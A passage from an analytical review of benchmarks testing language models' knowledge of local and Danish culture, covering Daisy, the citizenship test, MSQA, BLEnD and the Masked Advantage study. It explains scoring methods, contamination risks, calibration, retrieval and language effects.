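Schneider-Kamp, Nielsen and colleagues (2026), in *Mimir*, tested a set of small models on Daisy and counted only exact matches with the stored answer, which produced even lower scores. Exact matching is harsher on names than F1 because "N.F.S. Grundtvig" would score zero if the stored answer were his full name. The table compares these scores, in percent, with those on two English tests: MMLU, which is exam-style, and GSM8K, which consists of school mathematics problems.

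| Model | Daisy, exact match | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 0.8B | 0.7 | 51.5 | 49.1 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 2.5 | 62.8 | 73.7 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 7.3 | 73.9 | 91.7 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 8.5 | 79.5 | 95.5 |
| Apertus 8B | 10.8 | 62.1 | 66.7 |

Within a model family, larger models recall more. Qwen answers about five of 741 questions correctly at 0.8 billion parameters and 63 at nine billion. The larger of the two GPT-OSS models has an F1 score nearly twice that of the smaller. Models have to store facts in their parameters, and rare facts are probably the first left out when space is limited.

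This makes it an important gap that neither Nielsen and colleagues nor Schneider-Kamp and colleagues tested a closed frontier model on Daisy. The trend suggests that the largest commercial models would do considerably better than Llama 3.3, but we can't tell from it whether they would get 40% or 90% right. The "contemporary" models in the original study were already at least a generation behind the best when it came out, and they did not include the assistants that most Danes use.

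The multilingual Apertus does far worse than Qwen 3.5 9B on English exams and mathematics, but it gave about 17 more correct answers on Daisy. A difference that small could be chance, though Apertus clearly doesn't fall behind on Danish culture as it does on the other tests. This fits the Japanese finding that general ability and cultural knowledge depend on different parts of the training data, but comparing two models that differ in many other ways can't prove it. Even the best Daisy score in the comparison, from a model built in Denmark, was only 12.3%.

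### The citizenship test and general ability in Danish

The citizenship test is easier for a model partly because it supplies the possible answers. Imagine a model that knows a quarter of the facts in a test and guesses at the rest. With open questions, it scores about 25%. With three options per question, it also gets a third of its guesses right:

0.25 + 0.75 × 1/3 = 0.50

A model with the same knowledge scores twice as high on multiple-choice questions as on open-ended ones. In practice, the gap is often wider, because a model that doesn't know the answer may know enough to rule out one of the options. The Danish idiom test is also multiple-choice, so its scores are raised in the same way.

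The Danoliterate benchmark, from 2024 and 2025, uses 605 citizenship questions as one of its eight tasks. It measures what its developers call "Danoliteracy", a mixture of knowledge about the world, understanding of Danish and ability to write it. OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus models came top. The ranking had a correlation of about 0.8 with human feedback, which is good for a small set of automatic tests and suggests that people also tended to prefer the answers of highly ranked models.

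But the correlation doesn't show that the citizenship questions measure knowledge of Denmark. It covers the ranking as a whole, and people may prefer an answer because it is clear, well written or useful, even if the model has learned little about Danish history.

The statistical analysis makes a cultural component even harder to isolate. A single underlying factor explained 95% of the variation in the models' scores across the eight tasks, so a model that did well on one task nearly always did well on the others. If knowledge of Danish society varied independently of other abilities, the citizenship scores should have departed from this pattern more often.

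The 95% figure depends on which models are compared, so it isn't enough to conclude that Danish cultural knowledge simply comes with general ability. When the comparison includes both weak models and GPT-4, the huge differences in overall ability outweigh everything else. Among models of similar strength, the remaining 5% may be what matters. For example, SnakModel and the plain Llama 2 with translated tuning are the same size and scored almost the same on common sense, but SnakModel scored 13 points higher on the citizenship questions.

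EuroEval, a large public leaderboard for European languages, also combines many abilities into one score. Dan Saattrup Nielsen, who collected the citizenship questions in the DaKultur experiments, created it, originally under the name ScandEval. In slides from 2024, he lists seven kinds of task, of which only world knowledge is mainly about facts. The other six are judging sentiment, spotting ungrammatical sentences, reading comprehension, finding names in a text, summarising and common sense.

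The leaderboard's rank score is roughly 1 plus the number of standard deviations by which a model trails the best one, averaged over all the datasets. Lower is better, and a model that was best at everything would score 1. In the 2024 slides, the June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 1.16 for Danish, the November 2023 preview of its successor scored 1.20, and Google's open Gemma 2 27B scored 1.45. A model that anyone could download was thus less than a third of a standard deviation behind GPT-4 on average. These results are too old to show which assistant a Danish user should choose in late 2026.

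A model can rank high on such a leaderboard and still have large gaps in its knowledge. Nielsen and colleagues note that Gemma 3 27B, the successor to Gemma 2, is known as one of the better models in Danish because of its EuroEval results, but it came fourth out of five on Daisy.

### What published answer keys do to a score

Memorised answers may also inflate models' scores on the citizenship test. Applicants practise on past tests, so many websites reproduce them. Dan Saattrup Nielsen also published his collection of the questions as a file that anyone can download and reuse without restriction, so they could easily end up in training data.

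A model that trains on such pages sees the question, the options and the correct choice together, perhaps many times over. It can learn to continue that particular question with that particular answer, much as it learns the next line of a well-known song. It may still fail when someone asks about the same fact in other words. Suppose a model would get 60% of the questions right without having seen them, and has memorised the answers to 30%. Its score would be:

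0.30 + 0.70 × 0.60 = 0.72

The extra 12 points would look like knowledge of Denmark.

Nielsen and colleagues think such exposure is highly probable for most large models, but they infer this from how widely the answers circulate rather than measuring it. The search of SnakModel's Danish training text found no such overlap, which is some evidence against exposure for that one model.

This objection is also in some tension with the argument about Daisy. Nielsen and colleagues expect exposure to the citizenship test to produce high scores, yet they find that exposure to Wikipedia didn't. Both can be true if repetition and format matter. Practice sites repeat the same question with the same answer, while a Wikipedia page may state a fact once, in the middle of a paragraph. The difference between the tests would then come largely from how often, and in what form, the answers appear online. It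 wouldn't show that models understand civic life better than art, or that Daisy is a purer measure of cultural knowledge.

Daisy may now develop the same problem, because its questions and answers have been public since early 2026 on GitHub and Hugging Face, two sites for sharing code and data. The models in the original study came out before then, so they can't have trained on the finished questions. Later models might have, so a sudden jump in their Daisy scores would need checking.

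Nielsen and colleagues also object that the citizenship test checks the basic civic knowledge the state demands of new citizens, which they consider a narrow and political idea of Danish culture. They prefer the canon because experts chose its works for their artistic and historical importance, although they accept that the canon too began as a state project and leaves open who gets to define culture. For many users, however, civic facts are more useful. Someone who has just moved to Odense is more likely to ask an assistant how Danish elections work than who composed the *Telegraph Galop*.

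Researchers can use new editions of the citizenship test to check fairly easily for memorised answers. The state holds the test twice a year with new questions, so a model's score on old papers can be compared with its score on papers published after its training ended. A clearly lower score on the newer papers would suggest memorisation, provided they were no harder and didn't ask about events the model couldn't have read about. The comparison would need several recent papers, because each has only 45 questions and chance can move a score by more than ten points.

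## MSQA: frontier models on local facts from eleven language groups

The Daisy studies did not include the strongest commercial models, so they can't show whether those also fail on local facts. *MSQA* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 recent models, several of them commercial, on 1,064 questions about local culture in eleven languages. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with 67.9% correct, followed by OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with 55.1%. Danish is not one of the eleven languages, so what the results mean for Denmark depends on why the models fail and whether the same reasons apply to a small, rich country with a moderate amount of text online.

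### Questions chosen to be hard

Native speakers wrote the questions from sources in their own language, such as encyclopedias, official websites, dictionaries, news media and folklore sites. Each question has one short answer that doesn't change over time. One Russian question is where and when the first congress of doctors of the Tver provincial council opened (in Tver, on 7 June 1871). A Malay one is how many times mourners strike a gong at the end of a Murut funeral, for a man and for a woman. Many native speakers would surely fail such questions too, but Chen and colleagues publish no human scores.

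The writers could test their questions on commercial models before submitting them. The team then put each question five times to GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and Doubao, a model from the Chinese company ByteDance. When the models answered correctly in more than three runs, a reviewer rechecked the question and could revise it, replace it or move it to an easier tier. Because of this screening, a score of 55% doesn't mean that a model gets 45% of everyday questions about a country wrong.

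The screening also affects comparisons between models, because questions that GPT-5 could answer were more likely to be changed or dropped. This probably lowers the scores of later GPT models more than those of Gemini or Anthropic's Claude, so Gemini's lead may be somewhat inflated. Screening may also have narrowed the gaps between languages. If models know far more about American than about Thai culture, reviewers would have flagged more of the easy American questions, leaving harder ones.

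Gemini 3.1 Pro also marked the answers, including its own. Human annotators checked 600 of its decisions and agreed with 98%, with no sign that it favoured its own answers. Errors in the reference answers can also affect scores. One published example gives 1916 as the year Brazil became a kingdom united with Portugal, but the correct year is 1815, so a model that answered correctly would lose the point.

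### Scores by language

The main score, F, combines the share of all questions that a model answers correctly with its share correct among the questions it tries to answer:

F = 2 × correct × correct when answering ÷ (correct + correct when answering)

For a model that almost always answers, F is nearly the same as the percentage correct. GPT-5.5, for example, has 55.1% correct and an F of 55.6.

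| Language | Questions | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Doubao 2.0 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 151 | 74.9 | 58.8 | 58.4 | 53.3 |
| Chinese | 150 | 56.8 | 44.5 | 11.3 | 55.7 |
| Thai | 95 | 71.0 | 58.5 | 16.9 | 30.9 |
| Russian | 92 | 77.1 | 65.3 | 30.8 | 39.8 |
| Korean | 86 | 73.9 | 62.4 | 62.8 | 34.0 |
| French | 84 | 79.7 | 66.5 | 68.9 | 48.0 |
| Japanese | 83 | 52.8 | 48.0 | 42.0 | 27.6 |
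| Malay | 82 | 70.4 | 51.8 | 39.1 | 33.4 |
| Indonesian | 81 | 62.9 | 45.4 | 61.3 | 42.6 |
| Portuguese | 80 | 70.7 | 59.4 | 67.3 | 56.1 |
| Spanish | 80 | 68.2 | 54.8 | 61.6 | 52.1 |

None of these four models scored highest in English. GPT-5.5 scored 58.8 in English and 55.7 on average in the other ten languages, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Most languages have only 80 to 95 questions, so the choice of questions could move a single score by about ten points. The order of the languages also depends on how hard each set is. Japanese is Gemini's worst language, even though Japan is rich, populous and has an enormous amount of text online. Chen and colleagues attribute this partly to the Japanese set's larger share of questions on early history and belief systems, while the Thai and Portuguese sets are easier.

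Comparing models is safer, because they all answered the same questions. The weaker ones depend much more on English. Qwen3-Next, from Alibaba, scored 39.8 in English and averaged 23.5 in the other languages, and Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 54.8 and 37.8. Newer models have also improved outside English. From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5, OpenAI's score rose from 51.0 to 58.8 in English, from 45.1 to 58.5 in Thai and from 30.1 to 48.0 in Japanese. The gap is therefore smaller in stronger models, but even the best model got three in ten of these questions wrong.

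A developer's home language seems to matter as well. Doubao 2.0 Pro trails GPT-5.5 by 11 points overall but beats it by 11 points in Chinese. Chen and colleagues attribute such patterns to the amount of local text in the training data, though they didn't have access to that data. They support this explanation with a small experiment on the 84 French questions. CroissantLLM, a model built for French, got 13.1% right, while Alibaba's Qwen3, also with 1.7 billion parameters, got 3.6%. This is weak evidence, since it amounts to 11 correct answers against three, but it is consistent with SnakModel's results in Danish.

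Skill at general factual questions is a poor guide to MSQA scores. Among the models that were also tested on SimpleQA, an English test of short factual answers, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-Plus ranked second on SimpleQA but eighth on MSQA, while GPT-5.2 ranked seventh on SimpleQA and third on MSQA.

The wrong answers on MSQA resemble those on Daisy. In 47.3% of the MSQA errors, the model gave the wrong custom, belief, symbol or object, often a more famous one of a similar kind. In another 21.1% it confused historical events or dates, and in 19.0% it missed a local term or idiom.

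### A model that declines and a model that guesses

Unlike Daisy, MSQA counts separately the replies that commit to no answer, including refusals and statements of uncertainty.

| Model | Correct (%) | No answer (%) | Wrong (%) | Correct when answering (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.9 | 2.6 | 29.6 | 69.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 55.1 | 1.7 | 43.2 | 56.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48.1 | 17.8 | 34.1 | 58.5 |
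| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.5 | 38.8 | 21.7 | 64.5 |

GPT-5.5 almost never declines. On 100 questions it gives about 16 more correct answers than Claude Opus 4.7, and about 22 more wrong ones. Which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If a correct answer is worth one point and declining is worth nothing, the two models tie when a wrong answer costs:

(55.1 − 39.5) ÷ (43.2 − 21.7) = 0.73 points

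GPT-5.5 is the better choice for a pub quiz, where a wrong guess carries no penalty. Claude is the better choice for someone who will act on the answer, for instance when choosing a gift to bring to a funeral, because an error may well hurt them more than a correct answer would help. An "I don't know" at least prompts them to ask somebody else.

F penalises models that often decline to answer, which may explain Claude Opus 4.7's very low scores in Chinese, Thai and Russian. Chen and colleagues describe the Chinese and Thai results as a collapse. The previous model, Opus 4.6, scored 43.9 in Chinese and 51.0 in Thai, and Opus 4.7 is unlikely to have lost most of that knowledge. A model that declined 93% of the Chinese questions and got nearly all the rest right would also score about 11. Without a count of refusals in each language, either refusals or lost knowledge could explain the scores.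 If refusals are the cause, a Chinese speaker gets far less help from the model than a French speaker, even if it has learned as much about China as about France.

### Can users rely on the model's stated confidence?

Chen and colleagues tested whether three simple techniques could make up for missing knowledge. In the first, each model gave an answer and a confidence score from 0 to 100. If models gave lower scores when they were wrong, users could ignore answers with low scores.

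The measure for this is the expected calibration error. It sorts the answers into ten groups by stated confidence and compares each group's average confidence with the share of its answers that are correct. The error is the average of these differences, weighted by the size of the groups. Suppose a model gives 80 answers with 95% confidence and gets 40% of them right, then gives 20 answers with 55% confidence and gets 35% right:

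0.80 × (95 − 40) + 0.20 × (55 − 35) = 48 points

A perfectly calibrated model would have a calibration error of 0. GPT-5.2 had the lowest reported error, 34.1, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro with 39.1, Doubao 2.0 Lite with 56.8, DeepSeek-V3.2 with 58.9 and Qwen3-Next with 68.2. Most models were right only 20% to 50% of the time when their stated confidence was above 90%. Chen and colleagues call GPT-5.2's calibration reasonable, but its confidence was still off by a third of the scale.

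Gemini's error of 39.1 points doesn't fit its main score of 67.9%. Confidence can't exceed 100, so a model with that score can overstate its confidence by at most 32.1 points on average. Gemini either did worse in this experiment than in the main one or was badly underconfident on some questions. The exact values are therefore less reliable than the general finding that stated confidence is a poor warning of wrong answers.

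### Does asking repeatedly help?

For the second test, the team sampled up to 32 answers to each question. "Best-of-N" counts a question as correct if any of the N answers is right, and "worst-of-N" counts it as wrong if any of them is wrong. The team presents the results only as curves, which show that the gap between the two measures widens as N grows. Gemini's best-of-N score rises well above its single-answer score, so it can sometimes produce a fact it usually gets wrong. Where models had little relevant knowledge, both measures stayed low.

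Best-of-N makes repeated sampling look more useful than it is. If a model has a 10% chance of getting a question right each time, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one correct answer in 32 is:

1 − 0.9^32 = 0.97

About 29 of the 32 answers would still be wrong, and a user who didn't already know the correct answer couldn't pick it out. A fairer test would take the most common answer, which helps when the correct answer appears more often than any single wrong one. Chen and colleagues don't report that test.

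### Does looking up the answer help?

Retrieval, in which software searches for documents and gives them to the model along with the question, helped only a little in this experiment. GPT-5.2 and Doubao 2.0 Lite gained four to five percentage points, while DeepSeek-V3.2 stayed at 18.5%. The team didn't test Gemini 3.1 Pro with retrieval because they couldn't connect it to their search system.

DeepSeek's score is below the 39.0% the same model got in the main results, and Chen and colleagues don't explain the drop. The retrieval experiment evidently used different conditions, so only the changes within it are informative.

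A further comparison, for which they name no model, gives these scores:

| How the model answered | Score |
|---|---|
| Question in the original language | 21.1 |
| Question translated into English | 25.5 |
| Original language, with retrieval | 25.9 |
| English translation, with retrieval | 25.8 |

Retrieval added 4.8 points in the original language and almost nothing after translation into English. One likely reason is that there was little to find in English. An audit found direct English evidence for only 43 of the 913 non-English questions.

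Chen and colleagues suggest that the gains are small because search engines index obscure local sources poorly and because models fail to use what the search does find. The experiment doesn't separate these two causes, though the team could have tested this by giving the models the source page linked to each question. Gemma's results on Daisy suggest that search is the bigger problem, because when given a Wikipedia page, Gemma could extract Danish facts that it couldn't recall unaided.

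Retrieval could still help with the questions most Danes would ask. Danish authorities publish the emergency number and tax deadlines on prominent websites, whereas the date of a doctors' congress in 1871 may appear on only one badly indexed page. The experiment also used a single search system, and a commercial assistant with a better one might gain more.

### Size, wealth and language compared

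MSQA sorts its questions by language and has different questions for each, so it can't show whether models know less about small or poor countries. Myung, Lee and colleagues (2024) made that comparison easier in *BLEnD* by asking the same 500 questions about each of 16 countries and regions. The questions cover food, sport, family, education, holidays and work, for example what children commonly eat in a school cafeteria. Five people from each place supplied the accepted answers, and a model's reply counted as correct if it included any of them.

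Averaged over 16 models, the scores ranged from 79.22% for the United States, asked about in English, to 12.18% for Ethiopia, asked about in Amharic. That comparison changes both the country and the language. GPT-4's scores show how much each contributes:

| Country or region | In the local language (%) | In English (%) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 83.2 | 83.2 |
| South Korea | 81.0 | 69.7 |
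| Spain | 79.0 | 67.9 |
| Indonesia | 77.5 | 70.0 |
| Greece | 70.4 | 68.7 |
| North Korea | 49.3 | 46.6 |
| Northern Nigeria | 45.9 | 37.7 |
| Ethiopia | 25.9 | 46.0 |

The gap between the United States and Ethiopia is 57 points when the Ethiopian questions are in Amharic and 37 when they are in English. About a third of the 57-point gap therefore comes from the language, or from the scoring program, which can miss a correct answer when a word takes an unexpected form. The other 37 points reflect a difference in how well GPT-4 could answer questions about the two countries.

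Population explains little of this pattern. Greece has about ten million inhabitants, but GPT-4 did as well on it in English as on Spain, which has nearly five times as many, and far better than on Ethiopia, which has more than a hundred million. Wealth also explains little in the middle of the table, where Indonesia matches much richer South Korea in English. Sharing a language doesn't make results equal either, since the two Koreas differ by 32 points. The amount of online writing about daily life in a country fits the results better than any of these, although Myung and colleagues ranked languages by their digital resources and didn't count the text about each country.

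BLEnD covers no Nordic country. Greece is the closest parallel to Denmark, as a small European country with its own language, and its scores suggest a moderate disadvantage compared with the United States, much smaller than Ethiopia's. GPT-4 is also far behind current models.

Models can also confuse a country with its neighbours. Many of GPT-4's wrong answers about North Korea described South Korea, and many of those about Azerbaijan described other parts of the Caucasus. A model could similarly confuse Danish customs with Swedish or Norwegian ones, and an outsider would find that harder to notice than an answer describing American customs.

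### When models know more about China than about Germany

Tanwar, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025) found in *Do You Know About My Nation?* that models often did better on China, India and Japan than on Germany or Spain. Their test covers 1,760 wars, leaders, monuments and national parks in nine countries. The multiple-choice questions are about when a war began, when a leader was born, or which region a site is in. Each is worded four ways in each of seven languages, which makes 49,280 questions in total.

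GPT-4, the best of their eight main models, had these percentages correct, averaged over the seven languages:

| Country | Monuments | National parks | Leaders | Wars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 85.4 | 85.7 | 63.1 | 93.5 |
| India | 95.9 | 87.3 | 56.1 | 71.4 |
| Japan | 92.1 | 87.8 | 45.7 | 82.4 |
| Germany | 79.7 | 66.7 | 59.1 | 78.3 |
| Spain | 93.2 | 83.0 | 55.5 | 59.3 |

The pattern is common but has exceptions. GPT-4 scored higher for Germany than for Japan on leaders, and higher for Germany than for India on wars. Unusually poor results on questions asked in Russian also lowered the German scores for monuments and parks. That looks more like a problem with particular names or translations than ignorance of Germany.

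Tanwar and colleagues interpret these results as showing that a model's skill in a language is separate from its knowledge of a country. Seven of the eight models did better in Western languages on all four topics, but models did not generally do better on questions about Western countries. This is evidence against the simple view that models know the West well and everywhere else poorly. It is weaker evidence about culture, because a model can know the year a leader was born and still know little about how people live. The lists of wars, leaders and sites also came from English Wikipedia, which favours facts that English speakers have already written down. All nine countries are large, the smallest being Spain, so the test can't show how well models know a country of six million.

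### Swedish, and what the wider tests add

*MultiLoKo* (Hupkes and Bogoychev, 2025) tests models with questions written separately for each of 31 languages, of which Swedish is the only Nordic one. Hupkes and Bogoychev started from the most visited Wikipedia pages in each language, kept topics of mainly local interest and had native speakers write 500 questions per language. The best of 11 models, Gemini 2.0 Flash, averaged 34.4% across the languages and scored almost 35 points higher in its best language than in its worst. GPT-4o averaged 34.0%, with a gap of nearly 49 points. Models mostly scored higher in languages with more digital text, but Tagalog, from the Philippines, came second, probably because its questions were easier.

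The result that Hupkes and Bogoychev mention for Swedish is about translation and doesn't show how much the models know about Sweden. On questions translated from English, models did better with machine translations than with human ones in Swedish, Russian and Urdu, against the general trend.

In MSQA, replacing local questions with translated English ones left the ranking of the models unchanged, but it changed some models' scores in a single language by more than 20 points. A Danish developer could therefore use a translated test to choose between models, but not to measure how much the chosen model knows about Denmark.

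Models score much higher on questions that most native speakers can answer. *Global PIQA* (2025) describes a test of everyday common sense, for which more than 350 researchers wrote 100 questions directly in each of 136 language varieties. They aimed for questions that an average native speaker would get right, and about 60% concern local foods, customs or other culture-specific topics. Some commercial models averaged over 90% across languages. Each question has only two options, so a model that could answer 80% of them and guessed the rest would also reach about 90%. Even 80% is far above the 34% on MultiLoKo or the 55% that GPT-5.5 scored on MSQA.

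Scores here also vary widely between languages. On a companion set of culture-independent questions translated into 131 language varieties, the best commercial model scored 68 points lower in its worst language than in its best. The best open model averaged more than 25 points lower in the languages of sub-Saharan Africa than in those of Europe or East Asia. Danish is in the better-served group, so a Danish user is more likely to meet errors about obscure or purely local facts than a general failure of common sense.

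## The Masked Advantage study: asking in English or in the local language

In BLEnD, GPT-4 answered questions about Spain better in Spanish than in English, but questions about Ethiopia much better in English than in Amharic. Switching language could explain both results if it changes both how well the model handles the question and how easily it recalls the fact. Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026) tried to measure these two effects separately in *The Masked Advantage*, using about 80 models and 13 languages. They conclude that models usually recall local knowledge more easily in the local language, but that weaker command of the language hides this advantage in ordinary test scores. The study doesn't cover Danish, and the nearest language it includes is Dutch.

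### Two kinds of question, each in two languages

The culture-agnostic questions, 2,058 per language, come from Global MMLU, a multilingual version of the MMLU exam in which people have labelled the questions that need no local knowledge. The culture-specific questions come from regional collections, many of them based on local exams. There are 1,000 each for Hindi and Korean but only 136 for Dutch. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 translated these into English. Native speakers then rated every translation, and the team kept only well-translated questions that required local knowledge.

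Each model answered both kinds of question in both languages. A physics question has the same answer in Dutch and in English, so a lower score in Dutch points to weaker Dutch. Weaker Dutch also lowers the score on questions about Dutch law, but the model may have learned the law mainly from Dutch pages. If its score drops less on law than on physics when the questions are in Dutch, asking in Dutch may be helping it recall the law.

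Percentages are awkward for this comparison, because a fall from 90% to 80% doubles the number of errors, while a fall from 55% to 45% adds only about a fifth. Zhang, Fei and colleagues therefore used an item response model, a tool from educational testing that places ability and difficulty on one scale. If p is the probability of a correct answer, then:

log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = ability − difficulty

A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. Both language versions of a question share one difficulty. For each local language, a model has a separate ability for each of the two kinds of question, in that language and in English, making four in all. The study fits the abilities and difficulties to the recorded right and wrong answers. The abilities track raw accuracy almost perfectly (correlation 0.996), so the fitting mostly just changes the units.

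The study's three gaps are differences between these abilities:

GlobalGap = local-language ability − English ability, on culture-agnostic questions

LocalGap = local-language ability − English ability, on culture-specific questions

KnowledgeGap = LocalGap − GlobalGap

The GlobalGap is meant to measure proficiency in the language, while the LocalGap reflects both proficiency and access to knowledge. The difference between them should therefore reflect only access to knowledge.

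### The result for the group that includes Dutch

Zhang, Fei and colleagues sorted the languages by how much digital material they have, from least to most, and averaged the gaps over models:

| Languages | GlobalGap | LocalGap | KnowledgeGap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telugu, Nepali | −1.22 | −0.27 | 0.95 |
| Bengali, Greek | −0.95 | −0.26 | 0.70 |
| Hindi, Persian, Korean, Polish, Dutch | −0.76 | −0.07 | 0.68 |
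| Arabic, Japanese, Chinese, French | −0.54 | +0.22 | 0.77 |

For the group with Dutch, the subtraction is:

−0.07 − (−0.76) = 0.69

The published figure is 0.68 because the team rounded after subtracting.

If a model has a 70% chance of answering a culture-agnostic question correctly in English, a gap of −0.76 lowers its chance to 52% in the local language. On a culture-specific question with the same 70% chance in English, a gap of −0.07 lowers it only to about 69%. If the model handled the local language as well as it handles English and kept its advantage of 0.68 on the culture-specific question, its chance would be 82%. The title calls this advantage "masked" because the model's weaker handling of the local language offsets it, which makes the choice of language seem hardly to matter.

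The GlobalGap was never positive in the main comparison, even for French and Chinese. The KnowledgeGap was positive in 98% of model-language pairs. Languages with more digital text tended to have a smaller proficiency penalty, but the amount of text showed no clear relation to the KnowledgeGap.

### Size, origin and adaptation

Larger models in the same family generally had a higher LocalGap. The KnowledgeGap also tended to grow with size, but in some families it levelled off or fell, and in Qwen 3.5 it peaked at around nine billion parameters. The four closed commercial models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, had some of the smallest proficiency penalties. In most cases they answered culture-specific questions better in the local language, even without correction. Asking a strong commercial assistant about local matters in the local language therefore seems a sensible default, although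 the study can't confirm this for Danish.

A model's origin also made a difference. Chinese models had an average KnowledgeGap of 1.44 in Chinese, compared with 0.74 for other models. Models from the United Arab Emirates averaged 1.25 in Arabic, compared with 0.65 for other models, and French models averaged 1.05 in French, compared with 0.75. The pan-European EuroLLM averaged 0.64 over French, Polish, Dutch and Greek, the same as other models. A model built for one country may therefore gain more than one built for a whole continent, although these groups contain only two to six models each.

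Zhang, Fei and colleagues also tested five models that developers had adapted to a single language. The changes below are relative to the average of general-purpose models in the same language:

| Adapted model | Language | LocalGap | Change | KnowledgeGap | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krikri 8B | Greek | +0.39 | +0.65 | 0.83 | +0.32 |
| Meltemi 7B | Greek | +0.48 | +0.74 | 0.94 | +0.44 |
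| Bielik-Minitron 7B | Polish | +0.75 | +0.64 | 1.16 | +0.40 |
| PersianMind | Persian | +0.14 | +0.18 | 0.69 | −0.16 |
| AceGPT-v2 8B | Arabic | +0.31 | +0.36 | 0.54 | −0.16 |

All five adapted models did better on local questions in the local language than in English, and they had a smaller proficiency penalty than the general models. The KnowledgeGap rose only for Greek and Polish. The team infers that adaptation added cultural knowledge in those two languages, while in Persian and Arabic it mainly improved command of the language.

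That inference is shaky, because every gap is a difference between scores in two languages. A model that gets worse in English will have a higher LocalGap even if it has learned nothing about Greece. Kunz (2025) reports an example of a drop in English scores in *A Diagnostic Benchmark for Sweden-Related Factual Knowledge*. AI Sweden, the country's national centre for applied AI, had further trained Meta's Llama 3 8B on Swedish, Norwegian and Danish text. The model's score on questions about Sweden rose from 19.9% to 23.1% in Swedish and fell from 21.2% to 13.0% in English, largely because it answered English questions in Swedish. Most of the improvement in its LocalGap would have come from the loss in English.

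In Swedish, the adapted model correctly answered 134 questions that the original had missed, but it missed 92 of the 257 that the original had answered correctly. One of the facts it lost was that the Gothenburg half marathon starts in Slottskogen, a city park.

### Could the advantage come from the questions?

The culture-agnostic questions began in English, and the culture-specific ones began in the local language. Each comparison therefore sets an original against a translation, with the original on opposite sides. If translation makes a question harder by an amount t, it affects the gaps like this:

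GlobalGap = proficiency − t

LocalGap = proficiency + access + t

KnowledgeGap = access + 2t

The two translation penalties add up instead of cancelling. A penalty of 0.34 in each direction would produce the whole 0.68 for the Dutch group without any advantage in access. Each penalty would lower a 70% chance of a correct answer to 62%.

The actual loss is probably smaller. The native speakers had removed poor translations of the culture-specific questions, so the risk of poor translation is mostly in the culture-agnostic ones. *Global MMLU* (2024) used Google Translate to put the questions into 41 languages, and people then edited some of them. Professionals edited 38.5% of the sample questions on average in the languages they worked on, and volunteers edited 17.7% in theirs. Hupkes and Bogoychev measured how much machine translation lowers scores compared with human translation. Their three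 best models lost four to six points, from averages of about 34%, which is 0.2 to 0.3 on the ability scale. A loss of that size on the culture-agnostic questions alone would explain about a third of the KnowledgeGap. This estimate is rough, because the questions in their study had open answers and the effect varied between languages.

Memorised answers would push the result the same way. The English MMLU questions have been public for years, and many of the regional questions come from published exams in the local language. A model that has memorised both sets would do unusually well on culture-agnostic questions in English and on culture-specific ones in the local language, which would raise the KnowledgeGap.

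The subtraction also assumes that weak Dutch lowers a model's scores equally on both kinds of question. That may be wrong, because weak Dutch could interfere more with working through a long problem than with recognising the name of a Dutch minister. If so, the GlobalGap overstates the effect of weak Dutch on cultural questions, and the KnowledgeGap is too large.

These effects would affect nearly every model, so the 98% figure can't rule them out. The differences by origin are better evidence, since all models received the same translations. Losses in translation alone would not explain why Chinese models lead by so much in Chinese, though memorised Chinese exam questions might.

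Some of the study's choices limit where its result applies. The team dropped models that scored 35% or less on any set of questions, so the finding doesn't cover models that barely handle a language. Every culture-specific question began by naming the country, which removes the risk that a model assumes the wrong one. Dutch had only 136 questions, so a few odd ones could noticeably shift the Dutch result.

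### How much do models know in either language?

A relative advantage for the local language doesn't show how much a model knows in total. A model that answers 10% of questions about Denmark correctly in English and 20% in Danish has a large advantage in Danish, but still gets four out of five questions wrong. This is easy to overlook because the multiple-choice format raises scores here, as it does on the Danish citizenship test.

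Kunz's Swedish test uses open answers. Two student assistants wrote 1,293 questions about guests on a popular summer radio programme and about Swedish sports events, and each question has a human translation into English. The questions range from the competition in which the singer Tusse represented Sweden (Eurovision) to the brand of bicycle that a certain Stig Johansson rides. No model answered much more than a quarter correctly in either language:

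| Model | In Swedish (%) | In English (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 12.2 | 15.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 19.0 | 20.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 25.0 | 25.2 |
| EuroLLM 9B | 23.1 | 25.4 |

The models scored slightly higher in English, so these results show no open advantage for Swedish. Swedish could still have a masked advantage, since Kunz did not measure proficiency separately. The tested models were also fairly small, and in the larger study the advantage was most visible in the strongest models.

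The same data give a rough limit on how much better access could achieve. Of the questions that Gemma 3 27B answered correctly in Swedish, it answered 68% correctly in English too. That is 17.1% of all the questions, so the share it could answer in at least one of the two languages is:

25.0 + 25.2 − 17.1 = 33.1%

If Gemma could produce in both languages every fact it can produce in one, its score would rise by about eight points, but two-thirds of the questions would remain unanswered. The model may contain some of the facts these questions require but be unable to produce them in either language. It probably lacks others, and only changing the training data can fix that.

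Hupkes and Bogoychev also found that facts transferred poorly between languages. Of the questions their best models answered correctly in either the local language or English, the models answered fewer than half correctly in both. By that measure, Gemma's overlap on the Swedish questions is 52%. Unlike Kunz, Hupkes and Bogoychev found higher scores in the local language for most of their languages, by an average of about six points for Gemini 2.0 Flash and three for GPT-4o. People had translated these questions, so the finding is useful support for a local-language advantage. But the scoring required an exact match, and chat models strayed from the expected format most often in English. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored only 4.8% on the English questions for this reason. The same problem may have lowered other models' English scores to a lesser extent.

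Tanwar and colleagues, by contrast, found that models generally did best in English, even on questions about a country's own wars, leaders and monuments. However, they wrote their questions in English and translated them with Google Translate and GPT-4, so any translation errors affected only the local-language versions. Which language gives the best results may therefore depend partly on which language researchers first write the questions in.

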